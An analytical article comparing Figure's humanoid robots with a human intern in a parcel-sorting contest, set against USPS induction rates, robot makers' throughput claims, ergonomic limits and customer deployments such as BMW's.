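| 95% | 97% | 12,278 | 12,350 | Robots, by 72 |
| 98% | 94% | 12,666 | 11,968 | Gérard, by 698 |

All of these rates are assumptions. A person in a close race would be tempted to push a package through without checking it, and the robots were visibly making mistakes with boxes that week.

The packages might also have differed between the stations. If Gérard received more flat bags and the robots more boxes, he had the easier job, but the robots could equally have had the easier mix. Swapping stations halfway through would have evened out any difference, but no report mentions a swap.

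### One person against a team of robots

The contest compared two stations. Whether that was fair depends on what a warehouse would be choosing between.

If the contest had allowed only one robot, the robot would have had to stop and charge. Its battery lasts four to five hours and its charger supplies 2 kilowatts, so if it started full and finished empty, it would have needed roughly 56 to 80 minutes of charging over the ten hours. Working at 2.83 seconds per package the rest of the time, it would have placed between 11,000 and 11,500 packages, and Gérard would have won by well over a thousand.

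If a colleague had covered Gérard's breaks at his pace of 2.55 seconds per package, the two of them would have placed about 14,100 packages, 11 percent more than the robots. Many warehouses cover breaks this way when a line has to keep moving.

The robots came closest to winning under Figure's rules, which let them replace one another while the intern had no one to relieve him. Those rules aren't unreasonable, since a company that buys several robots can rotate them, but the result doesn't show that one robot does the work of one person.

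### Adcock's prediction

"This is the last time a human will ever win," Adcock wrote when he posted the scores. Figure doesn't seem to have held a rematch as of early December 2026, so nobody has tested the prediction directly.

The rest of the livestream offers a partial test. The robots placed 148,169 packages between the 81-hour mark, on the evening before the contest, and the end of the run. ForkLog says that the robots simply carried on sorting after the contest, so their 12,732 packages are probably part of that total. If so, they averaged 2.90 seconds per package in the other 109 hours:

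(109 × 3,600) / (148,169 − 12,732) = 2.90

That is slower than the robots were in the contest, so if Gérard had recovered and repeated his performance later that week, he would probably have won again.

Adcock presumably meant that the robots would soon improve, and past progress makes that believable. Between June 2025 and May 2026, Figure's time per package fell by about 3 percent a month. At that rate, the robots would have matched Gérard's 2.79-second average within about two weeks and his estimated working pace of 2.55 seconds in three to four months, by September. But the trend may not have continued.

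Figure doesn't seem to have published a newer package-sorting speed, and its public demonstrations since then have tested other abilities. In September, it showed robots running Helix 2.5 cleaning 30 San Francisco homes they hadn't seen before (Bernard, 2026, *Ce robot a fait le ménage dans des dizaines de maison*). In October, Adcock announced that a Figure 03 had walked on a treadmill for nine days, covering 348 miles in 1.2 million steps. He called it a side project meant to push the machine until it broke, according to *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (Le Fil Robotique, 2026). The robot was connected to a power cable, so the test was about mechanical wear more than battery life.

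A customer's warehouse might eventually provide a better comparison. A brief item in Backlist reports that Figure is entering a Reno logistics centre belonging to Catalyst Brands, the company behind JCPenney, Aéropostale and Brooks Brothers, but it gives no speeds. If the robots do the same work there as people, Catalyst will be able to compare them over months of ordinary shifts, with many workers and with packages that Figure didn't choose.

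Taken literally, "the last time a human will ever win" is also a much stronger claim than that the robots will beat this intern. For it to be true, the robots would have to beat even the best human sorters, including in short contests where fatigue hardly matters. A robot that averaged 2.7 seconds per package would have beaten Gérard's ten-hour total by about 400 packages. But in a one-hour race without breaks, Gérard would have beaten that robot by about 80 packages at his pace of 2.55 seconds per package.

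## How fast people sort parcels in real warehouses

Adcock was already saying on 14 May, three days before the contest, that people take three seconds per package, so he can't have got that number from Gérard's result. He doesn't seem to have given a source since. TechRadar put the human speed at "apparently 3 seconds per package", which suggests that its reporter was relying only on Adcock. Figure may have timed its own staff, asked a customer or used published rates.

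Several published rates for very similar work are close to three seconds per parcel. The most useful rates come from the US Postal Service (USPS), which has many sorting machines that people feed by hand.

### The closest human job

Warehouses call this job induction, which means putting parcels one at a time onto a belt that carries them into a sorting machine. Separating parcels from a pile first is called singulation.

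In a letter to a postal union, USPS (2022) describes the job at two of its smaller sorting machines. A stager brings a container of parcels to the feed position. A loader separates the parcels, turns each one label up and places it on the belt, where an overhead camera reads the barcode. The standard machine has two feed positions, and other workers take away the full containers at the far end.

Figure's robots had to place parcels with the label down, instead of up as in the postal job. If parcels arrive in random positions, both rules should require about the same number of turns. But the postal job is probably slightly easier, because a loader can see at a glance that a label is facing up but can't see a label underneath.

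### What the postal service measured

The best measurement covers 93 machines called single induction package sorters. From January 2022 to June 2023 they averaged 2,719 packages an hour, according to the USPS Office of Inspector General's *The Single Induction Package Sorter Machine Deployment and Performance* (2023). USPS recommends two loaders per machine, and at that staffing each loader's time per package was:

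3,600 × 2 / 2,719 = 2.65 seconds

The goal was 2,500 packages an hour, or 2.88 seconds per loader, almost exactly the robots' average.

People were slower on the small package sorting system, a larger machine with five feed stations. It averaged 4,233 packages an hour, or about 850 per station, in the first half of the 2020 fiscal year, against a goal of 4,500, according to the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Small Package Sorting System Performance* (2020). USPS's *Rise of the machines*, an undated item for employees, reports more than 6,000 an hour in early tests. USPS's *The right sort* reports at least 2,250 an hour for the small delivery unit sorter, which normally has two loaders.

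| Machine | Rate | Packages per hour | Feed positions | Seconds per package at each position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single induction sorter | Goal | 2,500 | 2 | 2.88 |
| Single induction sorter | Measured average | 2,719 | 2 | 2.65 |
| Small delivery unit sorter | Stated minimum | 2,250 | 2 | 3.20 |
| Small package system | Early tests | over 6,000 | 5 | 3.00 |
| Small package system | Goal | 4,500 | 5 | 4.00 |
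| Small package system | Measured average | 4,233 | 5 | 4.25 |

Three seconds is therefore a believable figure for a trained loader, wherever Adcock got it.

The 2.65 seconds is probably closer to a working pace than to an average pace with breaks included. USPS measures throughput per hour of machine time, so a break may not count if the machine stops or a colleague steps in. If a loader working at that pace took 50 minutes off in ten hours, as Gérard was entitled to, the average would be:

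2.65 × 600 / 550 = 2.89 seconds per package

That happens to equal the robots' average over the 200 hours.

The calculation assumes two loaders per machine, but the auditors found one understaffed site that sometimes had a single loader. If the machines had averaged 1.8 loaders, each loader would have taken 2.38 seconds per package.

Empty stations distort the five-station results even more. At the Columbus, Ohio, plant, auditors saw one or two of the five stations unused. The plant averaged 3,925 packages an hour in early fiscal 2020, which works out to 4.59 seconds per package for each loader if there were five, or 2.75 seconds if there were three. The San Jose plant is a better guide because it used all five stations, and each took about 3.7 seconds per package. USPS also expects the fourth and fifth stations to run more slowly than the first three, so even a fully staffed machine's average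 understates the speed of its fastest loaders.

USPS also reports packages per workhour, which counts the time of everyone who staffs a machine, including those who bring parcels and empty the bins. The national average for the five-station machine was 290, or 12.4 seconds per package. The robots' rate of 1,248 packages an hour is more than four times as high, but this comparison is misleading because Figure's robots didn't bring parcels or empty bins.

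### Faster rates from robot makers

Two companies that sell robots for this work suggest that people can be considerably faster. Plus One Robotics' case study *Pennsylvania Facility Turns its Sorter into a 24/7 Revenue Engine* says that manual induction "tops out around 2,250 parcels per hour", which is 1.6 seconds per parcel if that is one person's rate. Dexterity describes a two-armed robotic cell that sustains 2,000 pieces an hour as offering "human parity", which would mean a person takes about 1.8 seconds per piece.

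Neither company has an obvious reason to exaggerate human speed, since slower people would make its robots look better. But Plus One doesn't say how many people are feeding the belt. If there are two, its figure of 1.6 seconds per parcel becomes 3.2 seconds per parcel for each worker, the same as for the small delivery unit sorter. The workers may also be putting parcels on the belt without turning the label. A quick worker who only has to separate parcels could plausibly take 1.6 seconds for each, but that is a poor benchmark for the task on the livestream.

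### Why rates differ between sites

How parcels reach the loaders can matter as much as how fast the loaders work. One postal facility added a mechanical dumper and a feeder belt so that nobody had to lift parcels out of containers. Its average rose from 2,166 packages an hour in 2022 to 2,578 in May 2023. With two loaders, each loader's average time per package fell from 3.32 to 2.79 seconds. The later number is the fairer comparison because Figure's robots had a chute that brought packages within reach.

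Some sites used the single induction sorter for packages too large for their other machines. This saved work elsewhere in the building but slowed the sorter, because loaders had to lift these packages with both hands. In total, 33 of the 108 facilities missed the 2,500-an-hour goal. The USPS Office of Inspector General (2024) found that newer sorting and delivery centers didn't consistently meet their machine-efficiency goal either.

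A worker's reach also affects speed. *Stow* (2025), a paper on an Amazon robot that packs items into fabric shelves, reports that people put away small items quickly but slowed down for large items, for low bins that made them crouch, and for high bins that needed a step ladder. People would work an estimated 4.5 percent faster if robots filled only the top rows. The livestream station had no ladder or low shelves, which should help a person as much as a robot.

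Finding and reading labels takes time and attention. Intralox's *Navigating the Building Blocks of Automation in Parcel Sortation* describes a fully manual operation in which parcels arrive label up and workers read each one to choose its destination. The operation needs 10 to more than 25 people to sort 1,000 to 4,500 parcels an hour. At the upper end, each person sorts only about 180 parcels an hour, or one every 20 seconds, because these workers do the sorting that a machine does elsewhere.

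Sorting sometimes stops for reasons outside the loaders' control. At an Indianapolis facility, one machine stood idle for 13 minutes and another for 25 while staff waited for a supervisor to start them. Twenty-five minutes is about 5 percent of an eight-hour shift, which is larger in percentage terms than the difference between the robots' average and Adcock's three seconds.

At the same facility, smooth packages kept sliding back down a sloping belt, and employees pushed them up with a makeshift metal pole. James Pain thought he saw someone do something similar at Figure's chute. Such a helper would not be unusual in a working sorting center, but postal auditors count the helper's time.

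### A pace people can keep up

"Three seconds per package" could mean the fastest pace a person can reach, an average over a shift, or a pace someone can sustain for years without injury. Plus One's figure is an upper limit, while the postal averages come from many ordinary shifts. Neither measures how fast one person can safely sort all day.

USPS's older sorting machines needed an operator to position each parcel, which could weigh up to 20 pounds, and type a code for its destination. USPS's *Small Parcel and Bundle Sorter Guidelines* (1991) told managers not to require more than two consecutive hours of this work before moving the operator to another job. Operators had to type 95 percent of the codes correctly, which gives some indication of the accuracy USPS expected, though typing errors aren't the same as misplaced labels.

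A person who fed packages for two hours twice a day, at 2.65 seconds per package, would handle about 5,400, less than half of Gérard's total for his one long day. The station wouldn't have to slow down, because someone else would take over, much as Figure rotated its robots.

Workers at an international logistics company had an even lighter schedule. According to *Pinch Grip per SE Is Not an Occupational Risk Factor*, they sorted about 1,000 envelopes in 105 minutes, or 6.3 seconds each, including scanning every envelope and putting it in the right binder. They spent the other half of their 210-minute night shift setting up the workstation and fetching supplies. The study's finding that a pinch grip isn't a risk factor by itself is little reassurance for someone who handles twice as many items an hour for a full day.

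Ergonomists can assess repetitive hand work more generally with a limit published by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a professional body. The limit combines how many actions the hand makes per second, how much of each work cycle it spends working instead of recovering, and how much force it uses. The first two give a hand activity level, and the higher that level is, the less force is acceptable.

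In *Risk assessment of upper limbs repetitive movements in a fish industry*, for example, fish packers made 1.16 actions a second with the right hand and rested very little, which gave a hand activity level of 7. They used only weak force, so the job fell into a caution zone just below the limit. Workers who filleted fish had the same activity level but used moderate force, which put their job over the limit and meant the plant needed to change it.

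Nobody seems to have published such an assessment for Figure's task. If turning a package takes three actions with the same hand, someone working at Gérard's estimated pace of 2.55 seconds per package makes about 1.2 actions a second, much like the fish packers. Slowing to three seconds per package would reduce the rate only to 1.0 actions a second. Handling light bags might then be just acceptable for a full shift, while heavier boxes could push the job over the limit. On these assumptions, lighter parcels and regular changes of task would protect workers more than an extra half-second per package.

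Silva, Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Ergonomic assessment of postal workers’ pain symptoms and musculoskeletal risks*, link musculoskeletal disorders among parcel workers to the growing demands of e-commerce. They surveyed 32 postal workers about pain and used motion sensors to track the shoulders, neck and lower back of three. At the Akron, Ohio, plant, managers left two of five feed stations empty on one shift partly because employees on light duty couldn't do the work.

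### Fixed robot arms and better scanners

Machines built only for this job are faster than Figure's robots, according to their makers. ABB's *Robotic Parcel Inductor* describes a robotic picking module that makes up to 1,500 picks an hour at peak, with accuracy above 99.5 percent. Plus One gives burst rates of up to 2,800 an hour for its InductOne system, which the Pennsylvania facility installed in November 2024 and December 2025.

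Other systems use conveyors to feed sorters automatically. Körber's *Advanced parcel induction solutions for logistics centers* lists a rate of 4,500 parcels an hour for the company's VarioInduct. Parcel and Post Expo's *Exhibitor News* reports that two machines used together at parcel carriers, the Bulk Flow Optimizer and SmartPath, handle more than 7,500 an hour with no operator.

| System | Packages per hour | Seconds per package | Type of rate |
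|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 03 on the livestream | 1,248 | 2.89 | 200-hour average |
| ABB | up to 1,500 | 2.4 | Peak |
| Dexterity, two arms | 2,000 | 1.8 | Sustained |
| Plus One InductOne | up to 2,800 | 1.3 | Burst |
| Körber VarioInduct | 4,500 | 0.8 | Stated throughput |
| Bulk Flow Optimizer and SmartPath | over 7,500 | under 0.5 | Reported at carriers' sites |

The peak and burst rates aren't directly comparable with an average that includes every stop. ABB's advantage over Figure is small enough that ordinary stoppages could erase it. Dexterity's sustained rate is better evidence, though each of its two arms takes 3.6 seconds per parcel.

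These systems also have an easier job if they don't have to turn each parcel so its label faces the scanner. The livestream task assumed a scanner under the belt, but many sorting lines use a scan tunnel, with cameras aimed at several sides of the parcel. If the tunnel reads all six sides, including the bottom through a gap between two belts, the system only has to put parcels on the belt one at a time.

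Amazon's fixed arm, Robin, avoids the problem in another way. It picks a package from a pile, scans it and places it on a small mobile robot, so the label doesn't have to end up on any particular side, according to *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023). *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Robin fleet was handling up to 6 million packages a day. That is about 200 times the daily output of Figure's single station, but the paper doesn't give the number of arms in the fleet.

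Like Figure's robots, Robin can fail to hold a package or pick up two at once. When no package is easy to grasp, a robot could rearrange the pile first, but *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) notes that existing methods for this tend to be too slow to be practical. The researchers instead improved how the robot chooses a grasp and tested their method on more than two million picks.

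Figure doesn't seem to have published how fast its robots could put packages on a belt without turning them, which is what a company with a good scanner would need to know.

### Fixed arms or a robot that can walk

These rates support Marco Walther's argument, in the thread with Messerschmidt, for using fixed arms at a permanent station. If the station is busy all day, the ability to walk away makes a robot more expensive but adds very little output.

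The postal audits also partly support Karim Virani's reply that a humanoid can move between jobs. Between March and May 2023, 21 of 90 active single induction sorters ran an average of seven days a month or fewer because their sites didn't have enough packages. A fixed arm at one of those sorters would have been idle whenever the sorter was, while a humanoid could in principle have worked elsewhere in the building. USPS moved some of the sorters between facilities, but they can't be moved for just an afternoon.

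To replace a warehouse worker, the humanoid would also have to be good at the worker's other tasks. In September 2026, Figure reported that robots running Helix 2.5 completed 56 percent of household-task trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9 percent for a model trained without its human-behaviour data (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). A trial counted only if the robot finished the whole task. Warehouses are more orderly than homes, but a robot that failed at 44 percent of its tasks would not be much help as a replacement worker.

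For now, fixed equipment looks like the better choice for a busy permanent station. A humanoid makes more sense at sites with several part-time jobs, each too small to justify its own machine, but Figure hasn't shown one robot moving between such jobs at a useful speed.

### Results from customers' sites

Figure doesn't seem to have published throughput numbers from any customer's site since the livestream. Its most detailed account of customer work is *F.03 Arrives at BMW*, about BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. A Figure 03 robot there picks car parts out of large containers and places them in the right slots on a cart, so that they reach the assembly line in the order workers need them. It also pulls the cart. Figure argues that fixed arms can't do this combination of tasks, but doesn't report parts per hour, error rate or hours worked.

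BMW describes the project as a test. A spokesperson told Automotive Logistics for *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* that the company was focusing on "validating the application and gathering operational experience", and gave no target for how many robots it might use. BMW Group says humanoids complement its existing automation. Even if BMW published a rate, it wouldn't convert into seconds per package, because picking car parts and pulling a cart is different work from sorting parcels.

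The earlier model, Figure 02, helped produce more than 30,000 BMW cars over about 11 months. That is good evidence that a humanoid can do useful factory work, but the number of cars is a poor measure of the robot's speed because it depends on the whole plant.

Figure's competitors also had robots in customers' buildings before the livestream. When asked about the stream, Agility Robotics co-founder Jonathan Hurst replied, "Congratulations. We did that two years ago," Humanoid Guide reports. He was referring to deployments of Agility's humanoid, Digit, with customers including Amazon, the logistics company GXO and the manufacturer Schaeffler.

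Hurst's point about working for customers is fair, though he sells a competing robot. Digit is best known for carrying plastic bins, and its deployments don't show that Agility had matched the speed of Figure's robots at turning small packages. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026), Hurst warned that people who see a humanoid do one thing tend to assume it can do everything a person could. That warning applies to Digit as much as to Figure 03.

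Amazon's comparison of its stowing robots with human workers is a good model for a comparison at a customer's site. According to *Stow*, people put away an average of 243 items an hour in March 2025, about 8 percent more than the robots' 224. The researchers compared the robots only with people on the same floor, because the mix of items and the space left on the shelves affect how fast anyone can work.
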